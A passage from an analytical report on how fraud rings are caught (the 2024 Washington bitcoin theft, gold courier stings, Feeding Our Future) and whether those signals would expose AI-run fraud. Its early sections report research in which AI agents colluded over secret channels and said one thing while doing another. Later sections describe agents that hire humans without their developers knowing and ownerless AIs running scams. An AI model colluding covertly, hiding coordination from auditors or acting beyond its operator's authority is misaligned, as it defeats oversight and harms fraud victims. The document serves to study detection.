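Leniency can also work without the fear of prison. Companies cannot go to prison, yet they inform on each other. MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing its cartel with other European truck manufacturers to the European Commission. But a company has money to lose and will normally still exist when the fine is due. It is much less clear that either is true of an AI agent.

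### Whether AI agents collude

Groups of agents have coordinated without permission in real incidents, but experiments make it easier to find out why. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents shared tasks such as transferring hospital patients, allocating software work and scheduling meetings. The agents discussed their plans on a public channel and then acted. In some runs, the researchers also gave two of the agents a secret channel, and they compared these runs with ones that had only the public channel. They tested 19 models, with 20 runs for each.

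They measured collusion in two ways. The first was the pair's advantage over the rest of the team. For each agent, they calculated how much more reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. The pair had an advantage if they had missed out on less reward than their teammates. For the second, an AI model read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

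| Change when the pair had a secret channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Most models colluded when the researchers told them to put the pair first, but whether they did so unprompted is much less certain. The count of 11 models includes any whose advantage rose at all. Random variation alone would push about half of the 19 models above zero, and would produce a count of 11 or more about a third of the time. A secret channel also gives two agents more opportunity to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate that effect from the effect of secrecy. In one of their examples of unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it has chosen and suggests that they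 avoid duplicating work, which could just as easily be good teamwork.

The agents' messages and actions often did not match. Some pairs planned to collude and then mostly chose harmless actions, while others gained an advantage without saying anything that looked suspicious. Investigators who seized a conversation between two agents could therefore overestimate the collusion or miss an advantage the agents gained, unless they also had a record of what the agents did. Auditing the secret channel significantly reduced collusion, but an auditor has to know the channel exists. The experiment did not test whether an agent would report its partner.

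### Leniency for agents that report first

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose giving AI agents a reason to report collusion. The platform would grant immunity to the first agent that abandoned a collusive arrangement and handed over the relevant logs. Agents that reported later would get less leniency, and those that did not report could lose reward, access to tools or the right to take part. The platform could also run dedicated whistleblower agents, which would watch the others and earn a reward for detecting collusion.

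Penalties can change how some programs behave. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. When researchers penalised them for charging more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, and it approached zero as the penalty grew. The programs learned by trial and error, so the penalty directly shaped what they did next. A language model that has finished training might encounter a penalty only as a warning in its instructions, and the simulation provides little evidence of how it would respond to one.

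Idowu and colleagues raise serious objections to their own proposal. Leniency depends on a credible threat of future punishment, but an operator can easily copy, reset or slightly alter an agent. A developer might replace a penalised "Model A" with a "Model A.1" that differs by 1% and has a clean record. Leissner's bargain made sense only because he remained the same identifiable person throughout his seven years of cooperation.

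It is also hard to know which agent to blame. Investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but collusion between agents may emerge from their training without anyone having planned it. An agent might collude without anything in it that corresponds to knowing it is doing so, in which case it would have nothing to confess. Some fraud would be easier to investigate. If an agent writes to a pensioner pretending to be her bank, investigators can read the false statement regardless of what the agent knew.

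An agent might also falsely accuse a competitor to collect the reward, or two agents might take turns colluding and reporting each other. Human whistleblowers can supply documents that investigators check independently, but an agent might offer only a summary of its own opaque reasoning. False reports seem less of a problem where money has gone missing, because investigators can compare the agent's account with payment records, much as they checked Singer's against the wiretaps.

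Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, try to solve some of these problems with a deposit scheme for robots and other physical machines that work together. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins, which can fund a reward for whoever reports it. An agent making a report pays a second deposit and loses it if the report is invalid. Encryption hides the informer's identity, even from the system's manager, to prevent retaliation. In their simulations and tests with physical machines, the incentives led agents to defect and brought the system's performance close to its level without collusion.

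Their scheme assumes that every agent is registered and rationally pursues its own payoff, and that the manager is honest. A company might be able to meet these conditions for the agents it runs, so deposits could help expose unauthorised agents. In a fraud by an AI-assisted criminal, the manager is the criminal and so is not honest. An ownerless AI would have no manager and no obvious reason to pay a deposit.

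### The people who could still talk

Software could not have replaced some of the accomplices Singer needed. Only a coach could put an applicant on the list of recruits, and only someone at the test centre could let a stranger help with the exam. Software could have produced the fake athletic profiles and doctored photographs, and it might have handled many of the conversations with parents. There would then have been fewer potential witnesses, but they would still have included Tobin and Meredith.

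| Signal | Who or what gave it off | Human trait behind it | Would software give it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip about the Yale coach | Tobin | Fear of prison | No, but a human customer could |
| Singer's name, mentioned at the hotel | Meredith | A relationship with a customer | Possibly, if it dealt with customers |
| Recorded calls to parents | Singer | Fear of prison | Not for that reason, but its operator could hand over messages |
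| Payments from the charity | Bank records | Legal identity | Yes, if it used accounts in people's names |

Of the steps that exposed the scheme, the hotel meeting depended least on fear. Meredith named Singer because he was talking freely to someone he took for a customer, and an AI agent that negotiated with customers might reveal just as much to an undercover officer. If the agent was acting without authorisation, investigators may not need undercover work, because the agent's operator has its logs.

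If an AI with no owner ran the fraud, prosecutors could pursue only the people it had hired. Couriers sometimes lead the police to their bosses, and prosecutors could offer a hired courier the same sort of deal they offered Tobin. But the courier would have much less to offer in return than Meredith, who had known Singer since 2015 and could call him while the FBI listened.

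## The 2024 Washington bitcoin theft: luxury spending as evidence

The young men who took more than 4,100 bitcoin from a Washington resident in August 2024 bought Lamborghinis and spent up to half a million dollars a night in clubs, whereas Singer's clients bought something they could hide. The FBI arrested two of the men a month after the theft. Their spending is the best-known part of the case, but investigators identified them largely from computer evidence that would have existed even if they had lived modestly.

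### The calls to the victim

The group chose the man because they believed he had invested in cryptocurrency early and held a lot of it. According to court filings described in NBC New York's *Historic bitcoin theft tied to Connecticut kidnapping, luxury cars, $500K bar bills*, one of them first caused a false alert that someone overseas was trying to get into his Google account. The victim had already seen the alert when a caller claiming to be from Google's security team rang about it on 18 August. The victim gave away enough information for the group to open his Google Drive, where they found that he kept cryptocurrency with the exchange Gemini.

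The next caller claimed to be from Gemini support. Prosecutors say he was Jeandiel Serrano, then 21. He persuaded the victim to install a program that would supposedly protect his holdings but let the group see his screen. Serrano then got him to open files containing his private keys, the secret codes that allow anyone who has them to move the bitcoin. No bank can reverse such a transfer. An accomplice emptied the victim's holdings while Serrano kept him talking and the others suggested tactics on Discord and Telegram.

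The coins were worth about $240 million, though prosecutors have given figures from $230 million to $263 million. The thieves split them five ways. They were friends from online gaming who had carried out other multimillion-dollar thefts since late 2023, Kunzelman (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *‘Oh, my God! Bro, bro, I’m going to spaz out!’*. The wider group divided its work much as other fraud rings do. The Justice Department's *Guilty Plea and Superseding Indictment Announced in Social Engineering Scheme* lists hackers who stole databases, people who picked targets from them, callers, launderers and burglars.

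### How investigators got the names

The thieves passed the coins through a series of wallets, exchanges and mixing services to hide where they had come from. Serrano put about $29 million into an account at an exchange called TradeOgre, believing the money was clean. He used a virtual private network, which masks a user's internet address, whenever he logged in, but he had not used one when he created the account. The exchange's records therefore contained the internet address of a house in Encino, California, that he was renting for $47,500 a month.

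His rent did not help identify him, although prosecutors emphasized it. The IP address of a cheap flat would have led to him just as well.

Another set of names came from a private investigator known as ZachXBT, who traces stolen cryptocurrency. He was following the coins when a source offered him clues to the thieves' identities, according to WIRED. Over the next week he identified Serrano and Malone Lam, then 20, and shared his findings with law enforcement as he went.

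ZachXBT also obtained a screen recording that one of the thieves had made during the theft. It showed two people's Windows usernames, one of which was "Veer Chetal", the name of a 19-year-old from Danbury, Connecticut. Krebs on Security (2024), a news site about computer crime, reports that accomplices also called him "Veer" in several recordings. Tracing could connect the stolen coins to a cluster of addresses, but investigators needed the recordings to connect some of those addresses to Chetal. A source helped ZachXBT, so this part of the case looks more like an informant's tip than a success for software.

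### What the nightclubs and cars added

Spending gave investigators evidence about Lam in particular. While surveilling him, federal investigators saw him giving away handbags worth tens of thousands of dollars each at Los Angeles nightclubs. Club managers said that he tried to pay in cryptocurrency and was spending $400,000 to $500,000 a night, and one receipt came to $569,528.39. The managers could also describe what he looked like, which a bitcoin address does not reveal.

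Official registers would have been less help, because a house can be rented or a car registered under another name, whereas Lam had to go to the nightclub himself. Evan Tangeman, who found houses for the group, had false names put on the leases. Kunal Mehta, a launderer, allegedly bought cars through shell companies, apparently believing that police could not seize a car registered to a company. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly (2025), in *United States of America v. Kunal Mehta*, described those purchases when she ordered him held until trial.

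The spending also made it possible to trace the money back from where it was spent. ZachXBT found that addresses tied to Serrano and Chetal had received more than $41 million from two exchanges within weeks. Most of that money went to brokers selling cars, watches, jewellery and clothes. Brokers have to deliver what they sell, so they may know a customer's name or at least an address.

Lavish spending alone, though, had not led to the group's arrest. Lam admitted that earlier thefts had paid for everything since he arrived in the United States in October 2023. Tangeman was finding the group expensive houses from late 2023, and a video from earlier in 2024 apparently shows Chetal in a Miami nightclub holding an illuminated sign that read "I win it all". The spending went on for about ten months before the Washington theft, and the FBI arrested Lam and Serrano one month after it. Perhaps investigators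 had noticed them earlier and were still gathering evidence. But most rich customers have stolen nothing, so a club manager who sees a 20-year-old spend a fortune has no particular reason to suspect a theft in Washington.

Other criminals acted on the signs of wealth before the police did. A week after the theft, six men from Florida forced Chetal's parents out of a new Lamborghini in Danbury, beat his father with a baseball bat and tied the couple up in a van. Prosecutors say the men planned to hold the parents until their son paid a ransom in cryptocurrency. Witnesses called the police, who caught all six. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to an FBI affidavit, the bad feeling between Chetal and one of the alleged plotters began with a nightclub quarrel some weeks before the theft.

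Danbury police wanted to question Chetal but held off because the FBI told them it was investigating him over a cryptocurrency theft. It is unclear whether the kidnapping or the recording brought him to the FBI's attention first. According to the summary of *They Stole a Quarter-Billion in Crypto and Got Caught Within a Month* (Moxley, 2025), the cars, the bar bills and the kidnapping helped investigators, which seems about right. On 9 September agents searched Chetal's flat and found $37 million in stolen cryptocurrency, and he agreed to cooperate. In his plea deal he promised to testify against Lam, according to the Malay Mail (2025).

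Luxury goods were a poor way to recover the money. Lam admitted buying 31 cars, and 22 were still missing when prosecutors described the case to the court that autumn. By then they had recovered or frozen about $70 million, and well over $100 million was unaccounted for.

### Charges, pleas and sentences

The first indictment, announced in the Justice Department's *Indictment Charges Two in $230 Million Cryptocurrency Scam*, named only Lam and Serrano. Prosecutors later added racketeering conspiracy charges, alleging that the members took part in a single criminal enterprise. By September 2026 they had charged 18 people, and 11 had pleaded guilty.

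| Defendant | Part in the scheme | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malone Lam | Organiser | Pleaded guilty in September 2026, not yet sentenced |
| Veer Chetal | Took part in the theft | Pleaded guilty in November 2024, not yet sentenced in September 2026 |
| Jeandiel Serrano | Caller | Charges still pending in September 2026 |
| Kunal Mehta | Launderer | Pleaded guilty in November 2025 |
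| Evan Tangeman | Launderer who found houses | 70 months in prison |
| Marlon Ferro | Burglar | 78 months in prison |
| Tucker Desmond | Destroyed evidence | Probation |

Lam faces up to 20 years in prison, according to ABC News' *Man pleads guilty to orchestrating $240 million bitcoin theft from DC resident* (2026). At his first court appearance, a prosecutor estimated that the sentencing guidelines would recommend at least 14 years. The Record's *Scammer behind $245 million crypto heist pleads guilty to RICO charges* lists his next hearing on his sentence as 8 December 2026.

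Mehta admitted laundering at least $25 million, according to the IRS's *Cryptocurrency money launderer pleads guilty to RICO conspiracy* (2025). When his accomplices could not get victims' cryptocurrency by trickery or hacking, Ferro broke into homes to steal the devices that stored the cryptocurrency keys, according to the IRS's *'GothFerrari' sentenced to 78 months in prison* (2026). Tangeman took part of his pay in exotic cars. After the first arrests, he told Desmond to destroy ring members' devices, according to the IRS's *California money launderer sentenced in D.C. to 70 months*.

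### Ramon Abbas on Instagram

Ramon Abbas, a Nigerian living in Dubai, showed off his wealth to a much larger audience. As "Hushpuppi", he posted pictures of private jets, luxury cars and designer clothes to more than two million Instagram followers. He was laundering money from online frauds, including schemes that tricked companies into paying money into the wrong account.

In its June 2020 affidavit, the FBI used Abbas's Instagram account mainly to establish his identity. The account's records included an email address and a phone number, which agents linked to financial transactions and suspected accomplices. He had also posted a picture of his birthday cake, and the date matched the date of birth on an old US visa application. Abbas pleaded guilty in 2021, and a judge in Los Angeles sentenced him in November 2022 to just over 11 years in prison.

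The phone number and the birthday were more useful evidence than the jets, which made Abbas look suspicious but which a rich man may lawfully hire. Investigators had the number and the birthday because he wanted people to watch him.

### The net worth method

Investigators can compare someone's spending with their reported income. In Mehta's case, a report by court officials put his income from a holiday-rental business at $70,000 to $80,000 a month, while his lawyers' brief put it at $7,000 to $8,000. Kollar-Kotelly noted that the larger figure fitted better with his rent of $13,900 a month. Her comparison helps show how much money he had, but not where it came from. The government said his businesses were fronts for receiving laundered money.

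The net worth method extends the comparison to everything a person owns, owes and spends over a period:

unexplained income = rise in net worth + spending − known income.

Net worth is what someone owns minus what he owes. Spending here means money that leaves nothing behind to count, such as food, holidays and taxes. Suppose investigators suspect the purchasing clerk who invented a supplier, and reconstruct his finances for one year:

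| | 1 January | 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Car | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| House, at the price he paid | $280,000 | $280,000 |
| Mortgage | −$230,000 | −$190,000 |
| Credit card debt | −$20,000 | $0 |
| Net worth | $55,000 | $175,000 |

His net worth rose by $120,000. He also spent $50,000, and his salary before tax was $70,000. That leaves 120,000 + 50,000 − 70,000 = $100,000 that his salary does not account for. The calculation values the house at its purchase price because a rise in its market value would make him richer without giving him money to spend.

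His colleagues could see the new car but not the $60,000 of debt he had paid off, which the method also counts, so it can catch a fraudster who keeps his purchases quiet. But it depends heavily on the opening figures. If the clerk had $40,000 in a safe on 1 January and used it during the year, his opening net worth was really $95,000 and the unexplained income falls to $60,000.

The US Supreme Court considered that problem in *Holland v. United States* (1954). The Hollands, a couple who ran a hotel, had become about $32,000 richer in 1948 while reporting less than a third of that as taxable income. They said investigators had overlooked more than $100,000 in cash and shares from earlier years. The government replied that people with so much cash would hardly have endured the hardship the couple lived through in the 1920s and 1930s.

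The court upheld their convictions for tax evasion but warned that the method could trap innocent people. The government must establish the opening net worth with reasonable certainty, and investigators must follow up any plausible explanation from the accused that they can check. The court also looked for a likely source of taxable income and found one in the hotel. In a fraud case, prosecutors would still have to connect the money to the fraud. The clerk's unexplained $100,000, for example, could have come from a second job he hid from the tax authorities.

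### Fraudsters who show no warning signs

Living beyond one's means has been the most common behavioural warning sign in every edition of ACFE's study since 2008, but only 39% of the fraudsters in the 2026 edition showed it. The other six in ten or so either lived within their means or hid their spending well. Financial difficulties were the second most common sign, at 29%, and someone who steals to keep up with debts may never buy anything a colleague would notice.

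Another 16% showed none of the warning signs in the survey. Their frauds still caused a median loss of $94,000, compared with $125,000 for people who showed at least one. The difference could be because larger thefts pay for more visible spending, but it is little evidence of whether the spending got anyone caught.

Living beyond one's means is also weak evidence against any particular person. Suppose that 10% of honest employees seem to do so, perhaps because they have inherited money or borrowed too much. In a company of 1,000 people with 10 fraudsters, about 4 fraudsters and 99 honest employees would show the sign, so about 96% of the people showing it would be honest. Lam's nightclub bills were much stronger evidence, but few fraudsters spend half a million dollars in an evening.

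### What an AI system would buy

An AI-assisted criminal would still want to spend money, and he would have more to spend if agents made the calls instead of accomplices. But fewer people would be involved who could make mistakes. In the Washington theft, Serrano created the careless account, Chetal's computer showed his name, and Lam made himself well known in nightclubs. One man working with several agents might make all of these mistakes, or he might make none of them.

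| Signal | Who or what gave it off | Human trait behind it | Would software give it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange account opened from a home address | Serrano | A body, living in a house | It could expose an address, but perhaps only a rented server's |
| Name visible in the recording | Chetal's computer | Legal identity | Only if the machine carried its operator's name |
| Nightclub bills | Lam | Appetite | No |
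| Payments to luxury brokers | The blockchain | Appetite | It would leave payments, but to other suppliers |

An AI agent accumulating money for some goal would have no use for luxury goods such as watches, but it would eventually have to buy something that served the goal, most likely computing power, hosting or hired help. Cloud companies would see the computing and hosting purchases, since they know how a customer pays, how many machines they rent and when those machines run. Banks and card companies would see the payments, and freelance sites and the workers would see the hiring.

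Such purchases attract much less attention than a Lamborghini. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each AI chip, the $569,528 Lam spent in one evening would rent about 260 chips for a month. A club manager would remember a customer who spent that much, but a large cloud company has many such customers, most of them ordinary businesses. People who know the user don't see the rented machines, so they have no reason to wonder how the user can afford them. The clerk's colleagues can compare his car with his salary, but a cloud company usually doesn't know what its customer should be earning.

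Once investigators know which computing account to ask about, the supplier has a metered record of what it used and can switch the machines off. Investigators had no equivalent for luxury goods such as Lam's missing cars.

The operator of an unauthorised agent can spot excess computing more easily than any outside supplier, because the operator knows how much the agent was supposed to use. It can apply much the same subtraction as the net worth method. If a company allotted an agent 500 hours of computing and its systems recorded 1,400, the other 900 need an explanation. The check works only if someone compares the two figures, and it would miss computing that the agent bought elsewhere with stolen money.

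If an AI had no owner, investigators would have no salary, tax return or opening balance, so they could not do the calculation used to convict the Hollands. They could still trace stolen coins to a hosting company, as ZachXBT traced coins from the Washington theft to luxury brokers. The AI's most conspicuous purchase would probably be a courier's services. If it never spent the coins, there would be no purchases to notice, but it would also get no use out of them.

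## Cash and gold couriers: physical surveillance and decoy parcels

A fraud ring that persuades a pensioner to buy gold bars has to send someone to collect them. The callers may be abroad, using false names and internet phone numbers, but the courier has to come to the victim's front door at an agreed time. If the victim goes to the police before the last collection, officers can be there too.

Americans reported losing $311.8 million to gold courier scams in 2025, according to FBI figures in Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That is less than 2% of the $17 billion total, and most of the other frauds probably never involved sending anyone to the victim's home.

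### Seven hours on the phone with "Ryan Wilson"

In August 2024, J.F., a 79-year-old man in Narragansett, Rhode Island, was shopping online when a warning with a phone number appeared on his screen. According to a federal agent's court filing, *Affidavit of Brendan J. Cullen in Support of Application for a Complaint* (2024), the man who answered J.F.'s call accused him of buying child pornography and put him through to "Ryan Wilson", supposedly from the fraud unit at J.F.'s bank. Wilson said that criminals had used J.F.'s social security number and that the bank would secure his money. He kept J.F. on the phone from 9:30 a.m. until 4:30 p.m.

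Wilson first sent J.F. to Bitcoin machines, which turn cash into cryptocurrency, but J.F. could not complete the transactions. A man on a scooter then came to the house for about $30,000 in cash. Wilson next said the Treasury preferred gold, so J.F. bought $130,000 worth and gave it to a second courier. Staff at his bank told him it was a scam, but Wilson had warned him not to discuss it with anyone.

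J.F. went to the police on 9 September. By the time Cullen interviewed him nine days later, the callers were waiting for another $160,000 in gold. That was useful to the police because another courier would have to come. J.F. agreed to keep talking to Wilson.

### The staged handover

On the morning of 25 September, J.F. drove to a gold dealer who was helping the police and left with a box. The dealer had written a false receipt for $160,000, and the police had supplied two gold-coated silver bars. J.F. texted Wilson photographs of the bars and the receipt.

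Wilson stayed on the phone with J.F. from just before 11:00, mostly in silence, while a detective and a federal task force officer waited in the house. At 2:18 he gave J.F. a password, "moon", and asked what J.F. was wearing. Officers outside saw a black Mercedes pass J.F.'s road, turn around, drive past the house and park at the end of the street. At about the same time, Wilson told J.F. to tape the box shut so the courier would not see the gold.

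At 3:10 the driver came to the door and took the bag without looking inside. Officers followed him into Connecticut, where a state trooper stopped him about an hour later. The officers might have learned more by letting him reach his destination, but they could also have lost him.

The driver was Jirui Liu, a Canadian in his early twenties. He said someone he knew from the online game League of Legends had offered him $500 to take "some stuff" to a park in New York. Liu knew only the man's username, had spoken to him only through the game, and could not say for certain where the park was. He then asked for a lawyer.

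A courier has good reason to play down what he knows. Liu also said he was paying $2,500 a month to rent the Mercedes, which a $500 errand would not cover. Cullen asked the court for permission to search Liu's two phones and smartwatch, which might show whether his story was true.

### Parcels, rubbish and rented boxes

Some rings have victims post the cash so that no courier has to meet them. In October 2019, a sniffer dog on a random inspection of a FedEx depot near Los Angeles picked out a box containing nearly $107,000 wrapped in foil, sent by a 66-year-old fraud victim in Wisconsin. According to *Drug-Sniffing Dog, Dumpster-Diving Investigators Foil Elder Fraud Ring*, an article from AARP, the American organisation for older people, investigators then used a hidden camera, fingerprints and search warrants, and searched rubbish that waste haulers had just collected from certain addresses.

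A grand jury indicted a liquor store operator and two couriers, who allegedly used fake identity documents to collect parcels from FedEx and UPS. The operator told the authorities that people in India coordinated the deliveries. He kept a tenth of the cash, and other couriers took away the rest in black bags, so that they looked like customers who had bought liquor. He could say only that they "seemed to be Russian". His money transfers were more informative, because he and his wife had wired over $4,000 to people facing charges in India and the United States for running scam call centres.

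Investigators can sometimes monitor a collection point without stationing an officer there. In a lottery fraud in Georgia, a victim posted two Rolex watches to "Susan Quinn", a name that agents believe the ring invented. The next day someone tracked the parcel twice on the UPS website, and agents linked the internet address used to a suspect's flat. A bank's camera had also filmed the suspect paying in another victim's $70,000 cheque, according to Donaghy's (2024) *Affidavit in Support of an Application for Criminal Complaints and Arrest Warrants*.

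Rings can make surveillance harder by replacing the people investigators have identified. Gabrielle Russon reported for Court Watch on a 2026 Florida case in which the suspects allegedly received parcels at boxes rented in the names of sham companies. Federal agents watched them in Orlando, but according to the complaint, the scheme kept changing its members, companies and locations.

### How far the arrests climbed

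Eight months after Liu's arrest, a grand jury indicted him and seven others. By then, investigators had found about 300 victims in at least 37 states, with known losses of over $5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Indicted in Transnational Fraud Scheme*. They had also found a bank account that appeared to have been used to launder another $16 million. Six of the defendants were in custody, and the other two, who lived in Canada, were still wanted. The announcement did not identify any of the eight as Ryan Wilson.

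At least two of them had also been collecting from victims. The IRS's *Two individuals sentenced for their roles in transnational fraud scheme* (2026) reports that one received 18 months in prison and the other almost 14 months, which he had already served.

A similar operation in Oregon the following week did not get even that far. Rohrlich (2024) reported in *Online scammers con elderly couple out of $3 million in gold bars* that a couple aged 86 and 93 had lost more than $3 million in gold. Two federal agents had warned the woman in July, but "Michael Lewis", her supposed contact at the Social Security Administration, assured her he knew about them. She kept buying gold until October, when she mentioned it to her son, who took his parents to the FBI. Agents arrested Biao Lin as he walked away from the house with two decoy boxes in Christmas paper. He said a stranger in a New York library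 had offered him $200 to fly somewhere and collect something, though he had $5,000 in new notes hidden in his jacket.

Lin's phone and car led investigators to other crimes. Prosecutors connected him with four collections around New York and New Jersey worth $585,000, according to the Daily Tidings' *Prosecutor Pleads for Custody Order of a Chinese National*. The prosecutor called him a "linchpin" when arguing to keep him in custody. By his sentencing in February 2026, the same prosecutor placed him on the "bottom rung" and said nobody else in the case had been caught in Oregon, according to Meigs Independent Press' *Sushi chef who flew across country to pick up $8 million*. Lin admitted concealing a federal crime, and the judge sentenced him to the 16 months he had already served.

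Arrests like these tend to expose the courier's other collections before they expose anyone senior. In another Oregon sting, the courier had about 36 ounces of gold from a different victim in his car, Salem Reporter found in court records. In a separate laundering case, a courier's phone held more than 100 pictures of dollar bills. The ring used the bills' serial numbers as passwords, so each picture stood for a collection, the U.S. Department of Justice reported. Investigators also recovered 27 uncollected parcels containing about $285,000 in cash and $87,000 in gold.

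Some investigations have reached the people who send the couriers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jingbin Jiang and Su Jian Liu* (2025), prosecutors accuse two men of managing couriers for a scheme that took at least $5 million from over 70 victims. Other members allegedly texted the two men a postcode and an amount, and the men decided whether to accept the job. They then allegedly had the cash and gold brought to New York and arranged to turn some of it into cryptocurrency for members in India and China.

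In a $65 million fraud case, investigators reached more senior members of the ring's American side. Agents arrested the lead defendant, Hua Wang, in April 2025, when he was living in New York. He and several others have since pleaded guilty, and prosecutors have charged more than 30 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lead Defendant and 10 Others Plead Guilty*. Some of the evidence came from YouTubers who pose as scam victims. They delivered a decoy cash parcel to one suspect and filmed him confessing, Creator Handbook (2025) reported. The YouTubers ran their stings in 2020 and 2021, but police did not arrest him until August 2025. The ring had also worked with call centres in India, which were much harder for American police to reach.

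Nick Chase, a federal prosecutor in North Dakota, used to think mules were too minor to bother with. He says in AARP's *How International Fraud Rings Operate and Target Older Americans* that he changed his mind because mules know the perpetrators "extensively" and are often the only people within reach. Chase had worked on a Jamaican lottery fraud in which a mule, recruited by her boyfriend, carried cash to Jamaica herself. One of the ring's leaders, Lavrick Willocks, went to prison for six years. If Liu and Lin told the truth about their recruiters, they knew far less than she did, and offering them leniency could not have produced much more information.

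### People who work for AI agents

RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. Its home page advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests that users send someone to "collect a package". An agent can search the profiles by skill or location and message the person it chooses, according to heise online's *Rent a human*.

AI agents have used people for ordinary errands. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, a startup investor, lists an AI-managed laundromat among its live projects. The site was less reliable in its early days. Landes found in *Rent-a-Human* that a $40 job collecting a parcel from the post office had attracted 30 applicants but still hadn't been done.

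In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through software connections, including the delivery to the club in Barcelona. A person can also post through such a connection, so this doesn't prove that an AI agent chose the tasks. Only 14 of the 303 required someone to be at a particular place, and 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed had no worker recorded. Even so, there were already signs of crime, such as an advertisement offering $150 for each verified account at a financial platform, which Mehta and Deshkumar consider typical of money mule recruitment.

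### What a hired courier could tell the police

If an AI agent had played Ryan Wilson and hired Liu through a website, the police could have staged the handover the same way. The caller would still have had to tell J.F. when to expect someone, and officers in the house would have heard it.

| Signal | Who or what gave it off | Human trait behind it | Would software give it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
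| Arrival at the victim's door | The courier | A body | No, but anyone it hired would |
| Instructions over the phone | The caller | None | Yes |
| Evidence in household rubbish | People handling the parcels | A body, living at an address | Only if people handled the parcels for it |
| Look-ups of a parcel's progress | Someone waiting for the parcel | None | Yes, though perhaps from a rented server |

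The courier could show the police the job description, the messages, the payment and the address where he was to take the gold. He probably could not tell them whether he had worked for a person. RentAHuman's records might not help, since they labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through software connections. But a worker who answered a public advertisement and believed the job was lawful would have less reason than Liu to stop talking, and might report a suspicious job before doing it.

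The website would have more information than the courier. It assigns each account a fixed identifier, which allowed Mehta and Deshkumar to attribute 20 tasks to one account that had used three different names. It also holds the payment until the worker finishes, so there should be a record of where the money came from. Those records might identify an AI-assisted criminal, but if the perpetrator were an unauthorised agent, they could lead to a user who did not know it was hiring anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar found seven tasks from an account that appeared to belong to a coding assistant, and they suggest that such assistants could hire people without the developer's knowledge.

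If an ownerless AI ran the fraud, tracing the account might not lead police to anyone. But software can't spend gold, so the AI would need a person to sell it, and police could follow the courier to that seller. Investigators can similarly look for the people inside the country who host laptops for North Korean workers. The seller might know as little as the courier, though, and police would have no one left to follow once the proceeds were in cryptocurrency.

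This channel works only if the fraud involves something physical, such as a parcel to collect, a document to sign in person or cash to bank. In the scheme that Jiang and Su Jian Liu allegedly served, some victims paid in cryptocurrency or gift cards, which required no courier. Wilson also asked for Bitcoin first, and someone had to come to J.F.'s house for his cash only because the machines in Narragansett did not accept it.

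## Feeding Our Future: impossible claims and bank records

A fraudster who bills the government can be paid by bank transfer, without collecting anything in person as a gold courier must. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a ring in Minnesota received nearly $250 million by claiming to have served 91 million meals to children, according to the IRS's *Federal jury finds Feeding Our Future mastermind and co-defendant guilty* (2025). State officials doubted the claims in 2020 but had no power to demand bank records, which the FBI later used to show where the money had gone.

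### How a meal became a payment

The money came from federal programmes that pay for children's meals in low-income areas. The sites that serve the meals report how many they served to a sponsor, an organisation that is supposed to oversee them. The sponsor sends the claims to the Minnesota Department of Education, which claims the money from the US Department of Agriculture. The department then pays the sponsor, and the sponsor pays the sites.

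Feeding Our Future, a nonprofit that Aimee Bock founded and ran, was a sponsor. Sponsors kept 10% to 15% of the money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2022), so Feeding Our Future earned more when the sites it was meant to check claimed more. Its employees also took kickbacks from people who wanted to open sites. During the pandemic, the Department of Agriculture let restaurants join and let sites hand out food away from schools and clubs, while stay-at-home rules made inspections harder.

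Operators of new sites were soon claiming to feed thousands of children a day, some within days of opening. They backed up the claims with attendance lists. One group's lists named made-up children with fake ages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

### Who doubted the claims, and why the state kept paying

Before the pandemic, the education department received eleven complaints about Feeding Our Future, ten of them from rival sponsors, according to the timeline in the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Minnesota Department of Education* (2024). Most accused it of poaching their sites, but one in June 2019 alleged that it had asked for a kickback. The department repeatedly told the rival sponsors to settle matters with Feeding Our Future themselves, and it also asked Feeding Our Future to investigate complaints about itself.

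In April 2020, officials watched over a video link as a site handed out food. They saw about 30 children collect meals in 15 minutes before the director's phone died. She told them afterwards that another 1,800 children had come within the next hour. At the rate the officials had seen, about 120 would have come. The auditor found no evidence that the department looked into the difference.

By that autumn, the department was worried enough about Feeding Our Future's growth to alert the USDA's inspector general. In November, Feeding Our Future sued the department for being slow to approve new sites. It also accused officials of discriminating against minority communities and keeping food from hungry children.

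The FBI heard about the fraud from someone else before the state reported it. On 22 February 2021, the FBI told the department about allegations that Feeding Our Future was taking kickbacks and claiming for meals it had not provided. The auditor does not name the source, who may have been an informant. The department reported its own suspicions to the FBI in April, and the FBI opened an investigation in May.

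The department had stopped paying at the end of March, and Feeding Our Future asked a court to order it to resume. At a hearing on 21 April, the judge called the stoppage "a real problem" but did not rule on it, because it fell outside the existing lawsuit. The department resumed payments anyway. In June, the court held the department in contempt for delays in registering new sites and ordered it to pay Feeding Our Future $47,500.

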